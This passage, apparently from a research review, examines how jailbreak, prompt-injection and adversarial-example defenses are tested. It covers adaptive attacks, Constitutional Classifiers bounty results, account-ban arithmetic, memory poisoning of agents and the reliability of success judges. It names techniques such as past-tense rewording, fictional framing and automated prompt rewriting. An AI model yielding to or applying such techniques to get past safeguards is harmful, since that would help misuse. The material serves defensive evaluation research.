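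Counting papers with adaptive tests would overstate how many defenses had been properly tested. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen image defenses, most of which their own designers had already tested with an adaptive attack.

One of them, the defense that mixes each input with other images, shows how an adaptive test can go wrong. Most of its paper covers attackers who don't know about the defense, with only a brief discussion of adaptive attacks. For the version with adversarial training, the two kinds of attack gave very similar results. Tramèr and colleagues call this a red flag, because an attack that takes the defense into account should almost always do substantially better than one that ignores it. The paper's main text and appendix also describe the adaptive attack differently. In the code, the attack averaged several finished adversarial examples, when it should have averaged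 the gradient at each step.

The same warning sign appeared in the LaunchSafe test of Progent, where the adaptive attack did worse than the static one. Readers can easily compare the two results to spot a bad test, but the comparison can't show that a test is good, because an adaptive attack may beat a static one by a wide margin and still be much weaker than the best attack available. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary who spends whatever time the best attack requires, a standard that no finite test can fully meet.

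Researchers can at least report where their adaptive testing fell short. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) re-tested published jailbreak filters with an attack that wrote fluent text and targeted the quantity each filter computes. One defense couldn't be attacked this way within the budget. The paper identifies it as an exception, so readers know not to count it among the defenses that survived.

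### AlcaTRAz: a defense that admits its limits

*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, September 2026), which presents a jailbreak defense, is equally open about a larger omission. The defense inserts punctuation into a user's prompt before the model reads it, which disrupts many jailbreaks but leaves ordinary questions readable. An evolutionary search chose the positions and characters.

Reš and colleagues distinguish among attackers who don't know a defense exists, attackers who know it exists but not its exact rule, and attackers who know the rule and can optimize against it. They tested their defense only against the first kind and say so in the abstract. They claim no robustness against the third kind and recommend the defense only as one layer among several.

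The evaluation covered 33 open-weight models and 22 kinds of jailbreak, with each answer scored from 0 (no help with the harmful request) to 10 (full compliance). The share of answers scoring 8 or more fell from 49.8% to 26.9%. Usefulness scores for answers to ordinary questions, on a similar scale, fell only from 8.62 to 8.35.

A company could reasonably conclude that AlcaTRAz would stop many people who paste in jailbreaks they found online, though far from all of them. But the search for the rule used examples of the same 22 kinds of jailbreak, so the results cover only attackers who use familiar methods and don't know about the defense. A new method might do better even if its inventor had never heard of AlcaTRAz. The results support no conclusion about attackers who have read the paper. The defense did worst against a jailbreak that a program had found by random search, and Reš and colleagues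 note that adaptive attackers are especially likely to use such methods.

Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense, and Tramèr and colleagues would keep such results out of a paper's main body. This is sound advice for papers that claim robustness, but it is too strict for a paper that claims only to reduce copied attacks, since a static test measures that reduction.

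Static tests are also useful when a defense fails them, because the failure shows without an adaptive attack that the defense doesn't stop those prompts. A defense that passes still needs an adaptive test. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six jailbreak defenses against 100 publicly circulating prompts written in ordinary language, without adapting the prompts. A filter for improbable text caught none in 3,000 trials. A monitor that watches whole conversations missed 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks, although Pratap and colleagues had to supply part of its decision rule themselves.

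### Why researchers leave them out

Computing time is the most obvious reason adaptive tests are missing, but it can't be the only one. The re-runs of backdoor defenses took more than 170 days of computing, and similar demands led He and colleagues to run their adaptive attacks on only a small share of their cases. But many of the backdoor papers without an adaptive attacker used small image models, which take little computing to train. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, successful searches typically needed at most about a hundred queries. Skilled work may be scarcer than computing time, since someone has to understand each defense well enough to attack it.

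Self-interest gives researchers another reason to stop testing early, since those who break their own defense may have no paper to submit. This motive is plausible but hard to prove from published results. Croce and Hein's re-tests of image models nearly always found lower accuracy than the designers had reported. Either bias or honest mistakes would produce that pattern, because a weak attack can make a defense look better than it is but never worse.

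Reviewers' expectations probably matter more. Adaptive attacks went from rare to nearly universal in image-defense papers between 2017 and 2020. Designers had as much to lose in 2020 as in 2017, but by then the field had published prominent failures and guidelines for testing. Reviewers' expectations evidently led designers to include adaptive tests, but didn't ensure that the tests were good, as the thirteen defenses broken in 2020 showed. Lack of skill and the designers' own interests may explain more of that problem.

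Benchmarks make the static test the easy choice. A researcher can download AgentDojo, run its injections and report a single number that looks comparable with everyone else's. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) found 2,521 distinct groups of attacks in 932 papers, so any fixed set is likely to contain only a small part of what attackers could try. Benchmarks can also understate how much a defense reduces an agent's usefulness. Wang and colleagues point out that in most benchmarks the user's request states the whole task, which favors defenses that simply block outside information. Such a defense would do much more harm to an agent that has to follow instructions in a configuration file.

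Adaptive attacks are harder to reuse. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports difficulty comparing its attack with earlier ones because few have reproducible implementations. The published attack it used as a baseline succeeded in 2 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, while a version of its own attack with a budget of 25 queries succeeded in 6. Someone who reused the published attack could have reported an adaptive test even though the attack was weak.

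Outside researchers used to make up for some of these failings by breaking published defenses themselves. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, count more than 50 defenses broken this way in the era of image classifiers. They predict that this is unlikely to happen again with language models, because the models are expensive to run, automated attacks are inefficient, and few researchers have the resources or incentive to attack other people's work.

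So far the prediction looks too pessimistic, because outsiders have since broken the twelve defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second* and several others. The reasoning behind it still has some support, though. *The Attacker Moves Second* involved researchers at leading AI companies and a prize contest, while Pratap and colleagues used open models and public prompts and didn't adapt their attacks. A typical university group may have the resources for only the kind of re-test that Pratap and colleagues ran.

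### More attack papers than defense papers

Zhang argues that the problem with incentives starts earlier, because AI security researchers are rewarded more for attacks than for defenses. Zhang bases this on the papers cited in 16 review articles, counting each paper once.

| Where the cited papers appeared | Attack papers | Defense papers | Attack papers per defense paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security conferences and journals | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
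| AI conferences and journals | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |
| All, including preprints and other outlets | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |

All four main security conferences publish more attack papers than defense papers, with ratios ranging from 1.95 at ACM CCS to 3.50 at USENIX Security. Several AI conferences, including NeurIPS (0.82), publish slightly more defense papers, but computer vision conferences publish many more attack papers.

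The overall attack-to-defense ratio depends heavily on which reviews are included. Counting all citations in the 16 reviews, including duplicates, gives a ratio of 1.40. Leaving out a review of black-box attacks, which cites 172 attack papers and 5 defense papers, lowers it to 1.10, while leaving out a review of defenses with mathematical proofs raises it to 1.92. Zhang acknowledges that citations in reviews don't directly measure what the field produces. The difference between security and AI outlets is more striking than the 1.24, although it comes from the same reviews.

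Zhang suggests that attack papers are easier to publish, partly because one success is enough to prove their claim. Each new model is also another target. A defense must stop attacks while keeping the model useful, and a later paper may still break it. Attacks can be shown in a laboratory, but a practical defense may require changes to hardware or a production system. Companies that build such defenses often keep them secret, so the published record may understate the amount of defensive work.

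One counterargument is that a field has to understand its threats before it can defend against them. Zhang accepts this for new areas but replies that if researchers were only studying threats first, the gap should have narrowed between 2017 and 2022, and it widened instead. Another counterargument is that the world needs working protection more than further papers about defenses. Zhang largely concedes this but maintains that defenses kept inside companies add little to shared knowledge.

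Zhang labels a paper an attack paper if its main contribution is a method for exploiting a weakness, which would usually include papers that break published defenses. Rewarding new defenses at the expense of attack papers could therefore also produce more untested defenses and fewer people to test them. Zhang doesn't want fewer attack papers and calls for more realistic evaluation of defenses, but proposes no specific way to change the incentives.

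### Harder problems and proposed reforms

Adaptive tests may be missing because of technical difficulty as well as incentives. Rando and colleagues argue that security problems in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those in image classifiers. An attack on an image classifier has a clear goal, which is to produce a wrong label, but "harmful text" has no formal definition. A program that searches for attacks therefore needs a substitute goal, such as making the model begin its answer by agreeing to the request. If nobody has a reliable way to find strong adaptive attacks, designers can't easily test their defenses against them.

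The difficulty of adaptive testing varies with the type of attack. Researchers who test a safeguard against fine-tuning have to search over changes to the model's weights, which often involves a thousand times as many dimensions as searching over inputs. Researchers who want to test a backdoor in a leading model properly would have to train the model with and without the poisoned data, which costs millions of dollars per run. Companies also update hosted models without notice, so another team may not be able to repeat a test.

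Rando and colleagues consider the reply that the field is struggling because it has finally turned from toy problems to real ones, and the view that newer models are already harder to attack. They accept that newer models may resist typical attacks better, but see little improvement against worst-case attacks.

They propose that every paper state its purpose. A paper about real-world security can use a loosely defined goal if the harm is clear, and should be judged on whether the danger is real. A paper meant to advance scientific understanding should choose a narrow problem with a formal definition, as image researchers did with the norm limit.

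As examples of such problems, Schwinn and colleagues suggest testing whether an attack makes a model use specific slurs, which a simple program can detect. Researchers could also train a model to withhold a key unless it receives a particular hidden input. A successful input is then known to exist, so an attack that finds nothing has missed it. This test would replace a check that image researchers rely on, in which an attacker with no limits must always succeed. In early 2025, automated attacks on language models often failed that check even against undefended models.

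They also want more research on open models, special access to fixed versions of commercial ones, and public leaderboards with standard attacks. They think reviewers should discourage researchers from using attacks without public code. Abad and colleagues propose a shared list of baseline results, repeated runs and an adaptive attacker in every evaluation of a backdoor defense.

Narrow problems can also mislead, as Schwinn and colleagues admit. For example, people discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense got past most leading models, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. Leaderboards bring back the problem of fixed tests, because designers can tune a defense to the listed attacks. A standard suite can also miss weaknesses that a tailored attack finds, as AutoAttack did with the image defense k-Winners-Take-All. A leaderboard would help most if it also accepted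 new attacks from outsiders and lowered a defense's score whenever one succeeded, as RobustBench does for image models.

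## The tested model and the system around it

Even a thorough adaptive attack tests only what researchers targeted, which in most papers is a model on its own. Adding the rest of the product to the test can lower or raise the measured risk.

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, saw both effects in one product. Their team, mostly from Microsoft, had full access to a machine learning system with millions of users. Its weak points were often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. Testing each model alone would have missed these weak points, and making each model more accurate would not have removed them. For example, if one model failed to reject an invalid input, the next had to process data it was never meant to handle, and an attacker could use this to compromise the whole system.

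However, attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt, even if they knew every component and all of a model's weights. Evtimov and colleagues therefore suggest that a system stop responding after several suspicious inputs. A test that allows unlimited attempts doesn't measure the protection such a lockout provides. The paper doesn't name the product or give any counts, so it shows that both effects occur but not how large they are.

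### Road signs

Research on road signs gives better measurements. An attacker can put stickers on a sign to hide it from a car's software, or put up a poster to make the software detect a sign that isn't there. Of six papers from 2017 to 2024 that demonstrated such attacks with real stickers or posters, four tested only academic models and two tested one car each. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) also reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving.

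Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent cars from leading brands. Because the cars' software is secret, they used transfer attacks, designing the stickers on publicly available models. They rebuilt three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between models. The rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the originals or better, so flaws in the rebuilt attacks are unlikely to explain the results on the cars.

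One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limits, and one recognized both. These five pairings of car and sign type, with three attacks and two practice models, made 30 combinations, each of which the team tried three times. The attacks hid the sign every time in two combinations, both involving the same car's stop-sign detection, and never in the other 28. Their success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

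| Attack | Success on other models, as first reported | Combinations in which it hid the sign from a car | Average success per video frame on six other models | Calculated success if the system remembers signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The last column reflects Wang and colleagues' finding that three of the four cars responded to a sign even after it had been hidden. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. An attack that plants a false sign in such a car has to work only once, while an attack that hides a real sign has to work at every moment when the car might otherwise detect it.

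Suppose a car has m separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack works at each with probability x. If the chances are independent, then

probability of hiding a real sign = xᵐ,

probability of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

With five chances and x = 50%, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time but plants a false one 97% of the time. A paper that reported only the 50% would overstate the danger of hidden signs and understate the danger of false ones. When Wang and colleagues applied a similar calculation to SIB's measured results on other models, hiding succeeded 12.4% of the time and planting 64.2%. They didn't try to plant false signs in front of the four cars, so their low overall rate is not evidence that the cars resist such attacks.

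Memory also makes hiding harder for an attacker who has the model's weights. In that setting, RP2 succeeded on 56.8% of frames on average, but its calculated success rate against a system with memory was 6.6%.

Memory is only a partial explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that two attacks fooled has it. The test conditions may also have made the sign harder to hide. The team drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, so each car had about 22 seconds to detect the sign over a 50-meter approach, compared with less than four at 30 mph.

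Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is too high because they counted every car sold by five brands but tested only one model from each of four brands.

### Closing accounts

Closing attackers' accounts can make a hosted language model difficult to attack even when the model itself is vulnerable, much as Facebook's layered checks hinder spammers.

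Let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds and c the probability that a failed attempt closes the account. Each attempt ends in success, in closure or with the account still open, so

probability that an account succeeds before closure = p / (p + (1 − p)c).

If p is 1% and c is 20%, this is 0.01/0.208, or about 4.8%, so the attacker needs about 21 accounts on average. Closures don't change the average number of attempts, which is still 100, but the attacker has to spread them over multiple accounts.

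| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance that a failure closes the account | Chance that an account succeeds | Accounts needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50.3% | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 4.8% | 20.8 |
| 1% | 50% | 2.0% | 50.5 |
| 10% | 20% | 35.7% | 2.8 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.5% | 200.8 |

An attacker who practices on an open model and raises the chance of success from 1% to 10% therefore needs about three accounts instead of 21. The price of an account matters just as much. At $2 each, 21 accounts cost about $42, which will deter hardly anyone. If an identity check raises the price to $200, the same 21 accounts cost about $4,200.

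An attacker who wanted eight answers would need about 159 accounts if each answer required a separate search, but still only about 21 if the first successful prompt also worked for the other seven questions. Account closures therefore offer much less protection against a jailbreak that works on many questions, especially if whoever finds it shares it.

The calculation assumes that a new account starts with a clean record. If the company can link accounts through a payment card or device, it will close later accounts sooner, and the attacker will need more of them. Strict closure rules also affect ordinary customers. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks one harmless request in 2,000, and each block has a 20% chance of closing the account. A customer who sends 1,000 harmless requests then has nearly a 10% chance of losing the account. To avoid this, a company might wait for repeated warnings or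 have a person check each case, but this also gives attackers more attempts.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that screen a user's messages and the model's replies. They learn from examples that a language model writes using a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) assume a non-expert attacker who wants help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Such a person needs detailed help with many steps and can't easily tell whether an answer is correct. The filters are therefore meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a field. Under this threat model, the defense can succeed even if it occasionally leaks an answer.

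The team tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They knew how the system was built, and most could resubmit after learning which answers had counted. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. No participant answered more than six in as much detail as an unrestricted model, even when the team combined all of that person's reports.

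Sharma and colleagues use this record to estimate how much help an attacker would get with a long process. They assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If ten steps each required a detailed answer, the attacker would get all ten only 0.6% of the time. An attacker hiding a road sign from a car that remembers signs it has seen also has to succeed every time. But the estimate assumes the steps are independent, and real attackers could also retry a step or find the missing information elsewhere.

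The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical as a product. An improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test, it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without filters. However, bounty participants never attacked the improved version, so their failure to find a universal jailbreak doesn't show how well it would resist their attacks.

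One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The cause was an error in the surrounding software, which let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged a reply as harmful. A test of the filter alone would have counted those replies as blocked.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the same work, gives the results of a week-long public demonstration in which 339 people had more than 300,000 chats with the system. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants had two advantages over people attacking a real service: an automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week. But people who attack a real service aren't limited to a week.

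*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that evaluates each reply together with the request that led to it. A check of the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger filter. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. In about 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

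Testers had found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the earlier system, nearly four times the new system's rate of one in 198,000. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 on average, and would reveal one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The new system is probably stronger, but these counts are too small to prove it.

Test results can depend heavily on who is testing. No one in the bounty program for an intermediate version found a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the program later found several, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result was therefore reasonable evidence that the version could resist attackers like the participants, but poor evidence that it could resist experts.

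*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, describes an automated attack that got past Constitutional Classifiers with about 660,000 queries. A similar attack on OpenAI's filter for GPT-5 took about 800,000 queries, using accounts that were exempt from bans. If one query in 1,000 had led to a ban, that attack would have used up about 800 accounts. Its success is strong evidence that the filter can be beaten on its own, but much weaker evidence that it can be beaten when combined with bans. Computer Weekly reports that the institute got around the safeguards of every system it tested, although the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

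A filter also protects only the traffic that passes through it. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Tests of the filters don't apply to those exchanges.

### From test results to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer, based on guidance from the UK AI Security Institute. Under this guidance, the developer first specifies the attackers and harms that the safeguards must address, then describes the safeguards, tests them, and combines the evidence into an argument. Developers who follow it therefore have to state whom they are defending against, and readers can question that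 choice.

Clymer and colleagues assume the attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Testers should be more capable than such novices on average, have at least the same resources, and earn large sums for getting past the safeguards.

In the main test, testers keep their accounts so that they can spend more time looking for weaknesses. The developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds to their recorded time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account. In the earlier example with a 20% chance of closure, an attacker loses about 20 accounts on average before succeeding. If replacing each one takes two hours, the bans add about 40 hours.

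The safety case then asks how many attackers would put up with the delay. Let Q be the number of requests an attacker would complete per week without safeguards, and E(r) the total time spent evading safeguards to complete r requests. Then

time needed for r requests = r/Q + E(r).

Suppose a project needs 100 requests, an unrestricted model would handle 20 a week, and getting past the safeguards adds 15 weeks. The work then takes 20 weeks instead of five. If 40% of would-be attackers would persist for five weeks but only 5% for 20, the safeguards stop seven-eighths of those who would otherwise have finished.

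Someone may also publish a universal jailbreak after the model is released. Clymer and colleagues simulate this by letting all safeguards fail at once. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable level, because novices need time to carry out their plans. The developer promises to respond within one month by repairing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. This promise would offer little protection if a few requests or a few days were enough to cause great harm.

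They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It is still useful because its assumptions are explicit. A reader who thinks attackers are more patient, or accounts easier to replace, can change the relevant number and see whether the conclusion still holds. The argument covers only novices, so its conclusion doesn't extend to experts or governments.

A developer can respond within a month only if it notices the attacks. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's model Claude assesses each conversation after replying. At a setting that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, the method flagged 94% of the high-priority cases that a stronger classifier had identified. That figure excludes misuse the stronger classifier missed. The same setting would raise about 10,000 false alarms in a million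 harmless conversations, far too many to justify closing accounts automatically.

Monitoring is harder when a company keeps no record of its customers' conversations. In November 2026, Anthropic released a test version of a tool for customers whose conversations it doesn't keep. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that the tool looks for misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud. If a test assumes this kind of monitoring, its results don't apply to customers who lack it.

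Governments and companies can disagree about whether to judge a model by one bypass or by the whole system. In 2026, Anthropic disabled its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US order concerning foreign nationals' access. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the company objected that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be enough to remove a commercial model, and pointed to its monitoring and its 30-day retention of customer data.

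The models returned by July with a new filter. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the filter blocks the technique behind the order in over 99% of cases. This figure is for a known technique, so it is weak evidence of how the filter would perform against attackers who look for a way around it. In November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could keep up.

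### More ways into an agent

For an agent, a test of the bare model is more likely to understate the risk, because it leaves out the agent's tools, memory and outside sources. Suppose an agent reads five outside sources during a task, each with an independent 2% chance of containing planted instructions that work. The attacker needs only one to succeed, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%.

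*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* divides an agent into seven layers, including its model, memory and tools, and argues that a safeguard in one layer can't detect an attack confined to another. Memory also allows delayed attacks, since a document that an agent reads today could plant a false record that changes what it does weeks later, in an unrelated task. A filter that checks each conversation separately might detect nothing unusual on either day. In MINJA, an attack that the survey covers, the attacker could only send queries but still planted false records in an agent's memory 98.2% of the time.

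The survey found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, so an agent could score well on every benchmark reviewed and still be vulnerable to a poisoned memory. Rules enforced outside the model can limit the damage by blocking forbidden actions, whichever route the attacker used.

Public evidence about real attackers is clearer for misuse by an agent's own users than for prompt injection. Zhang and colleagues describe a spying campaign, reported in late 2025, in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attempt break-ins at about 30 organizations. The agent carried out most of the operation by itself. By September 2026, criminal groups and politically motivated hackers were running similar campaigns. These attackers instructed the agent directly rather than planting text for someone else's agent to read. A threat model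 that includes only novices would not cover all of them.

The survey cites the spying campaign and ShadowPrompt, a vulnerability in Claude's browser extension, as confirmation that attackers are exploiting agents. The campaign supports the claim that attackers are misusing agents, but a vulnerability shows only that an attack was possible. The survey also opens with three "production incidents", including the poisoned memory, but describes each as something that can happen and gives no date or victim.

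These examples therefore can't show how often prompt injection harms users of real products. A shortage of confirmed cases would not be strong evidence of safety either, because a user whose agent has a poisoned memory may never trace its mistake to a document it read weeks earlier.

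## What counts as a successful attack

An attacker may want to build a weapon, empty a bank account or find out whether a neighbor has been a patient at a particular hospital. Researchers can rarely test for such outcomes, so they replace the attacker's goal with a simpler measure, such as whether a language model refused a request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the goal from the measure. Under its scheme, the threat model defines which responses count as a success, and a judge (a person, a word search or another language model) only approximates that definition. A definition can be precise but useless, such as one that counts a response as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus", an example from the paper.

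### Several success rates from one log

Papers use "attack success rate" for the share of attempts that succeed, the share of goals reached after many attempts, and the share of goals that a single attack reaches. Suppose a researcher tries four jailbreak prompts once each on five forbidden requests, with these invented results:

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Request 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
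| Prompt A | Success | Success | – | – | – |
| Prompt B | – | – | Success | – | – |
| Prompt C | – | – | – | Success | – |
| Prompt D | Success | – | – | – | – |

Five of the 20 attempts succeeded (25%). Four of the five requests got an answer from at least one prompt (80%), and the best single prompt worked on two requests (40%). A defense paper could report 25% and an attack paper 80% from the same results, and both figures would be correct.

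The success rate per attempt matters most when the attacker loses something, such as an account, with each failure. The rate per request matters most for an attacker who will keep trying to get one particular answer. The number of requests that a single prompt works on matters most when people share the prompt online or when a project needs many answers.

Measured success can be much higher when the attacker may use a different jailbreak for each request. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested 37 jailbreak methods on 313 forbidden requests and scored the answers from 0 to 1. On each of three models, the best single method averaged 0.74. Picking the best method separately for each request raised the average to between 0.95 and 0.99. These higher averages assume the attacker can tell which of the 37 answers is best, but someone who needs the model's help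 may not be able to.

Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing success rates that allow different numbers of attempts to comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much this can matter. On the small model Vicuna, an attack that rewrites requests succeeded on 64% of them, and DeepInception, which sets requests in a fictional story, succeeded on 32%. But the rewriting attack could draw up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one. When each could draw up to five, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The change also left the rewriting attack with one starting point instead of five, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

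Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak. With one response per request, none succeeded. With 100 responses per request, half of the requests got at least one answer that a fairly strict judge counted as harmful. A paper that tries its jailbreak 100 times should also try the plain request 100 times, or it will credit the jailbreak with successes that came from repetition. They ran each experiment once, on small models, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

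### Willing but empty answers

The oldest way to score a jailbreak is to search the response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count the attack as a success if none appear. One paper reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 just by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

They then paid five people to rate 1,361 responses to 60 forbidden requests, produced by four models under 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the phrase search rated responses 0.484 higher than people did on average. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 Turbo in the wrong order (the correlation with the human ranking was −0.39), so a developer who relied on it might have worked on the wrong attacks first. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the response is a refusal and how specific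 and convincing it is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A willing answer with no content scores 0, the same as a refusal. On average, this judge came within 0.012 of the human ratings.

Nguyen and colleagues applied three judges to eight attacks on three small models. The table gives the share of 150 cases that each judge counted as successes for three of the attacks. The judge in the last column uses StrongREJECT's instructions with a different language model, and nobody has separately checked its accuracy.

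| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |

Translation was the best of the eight attacks according to the first two judges and the worst according to the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the translated responses from Vicuna and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. The classifier wasn't consistently stricter or more lenient than the StrongREJECT instructions, so no simple correction would convert one set of results into the other.

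A high StrongREJECT score doesn't establish that a jailbreak is dangerous. Souly and colleagues chose requests that someone with internet access could answer within an hour. This makes the answers easy to check, but it means a successful jailbreak may have given attackers nothing they couldn't have found with a search engine.

### When a judge's errors help attackers or defenders

A judge that counts empty answers as successes inflates the success rates in attack papers, and it can also make a defense look more effective than it is. In the test above, a filter that blocked every translated request would seem to cut the success rate by 96 percentage points, but by the stricter judge's measure it would cut the rate of harmful answers by only 2.7 points.

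A judge that misses harmful answers makes defenses look safer than they are. OpenAI's moderation filter, used as a judge, rated responses 0.161 lower than people did. For responses that people considered at least partly harmful, its average error was 0.761, close to the largest possible. Rando and colleagues add that a defense can score almost perfectly if its filter resembles the judge, because both miss the same harmful answers. They also note that an attack can fool the judge itself.

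*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges on two sets of responses that people had labeled. One set had 400 responses. The other had 330, with all refusals removed, and people had labeled 73 of them successful jailbreaks.

On the harder set of 330 responses, the judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, but a judge that labeled everything a failure would have agreed 77.9% of the time. Only 64.7% of the responses that JailbreakBench's judge counted as successes really were. These percentages imply 30 false alarms and 18 misses, so it would have reported 85 successes instead of 73. The totals are fairly close only because the two kinds of error partly cancel out, which they may not do for a single attack or defense.

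JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, did best on both sets, with 92.3% and 95.2% agreement. StrongREJECT came second on both. JADES's developers created one of the two sets, but JADES also led on the other, so favoritism is unlikely to explain its result. Mu ran five of the six judges on the same language model, so the comparison is a better guide to their scoring methods than to the tools as released.

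Even a good judge becomes unreliable when an attack needs only one success in many tries. JADES wrongly marked 3.9% of the failed jailbreaks in the harder set as successful. If its errors were independent, it would mark at least one of 100 such failures as successful 98% of the time. In the test with 100 responses per request, searching for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100%, the StrongREJECT instructions gave 50%, and an informal reading by one of the researchers gave about 42%. Papers that report success within many attempts should therefore have people check the responses judged successful, as *The Attacker Moves Second* did.

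### How useful are the answers?

Judging whether a weapon recipe would work takes rare expertise. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by making models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse mathematics or biology, broke the refusals with eight kinds of jailbreak, and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy that the jailbreak costs:

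tax = (original accuracy − accuracy of jailbroken answers) / original accuracy,

with the second accuracy calculated only over questions that the model answered.

An attack called PAIR, in which another model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, reduced the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics by about 91%. Putting many examples of compliance in the prompt reduced it only slightly. In another test, the researchers reworded mathematics problems to involve harmful subjects, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's safety training made it refuse. Some attacks got the model to answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by as much as 26%.

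An attack's success rate had no clear relationship to its tax, the percentage by which the answers it gets are less accurate than an unrestricted model's, so ranking attacks by success rate alone can mislead. Suppose one attack gets answers 90% of the time with a tax of 80%, and another gets them 50% of the time with a tax of 5%. The first yields 18% as many correct answers as an unrestricted model, and the second yields 47.5%.

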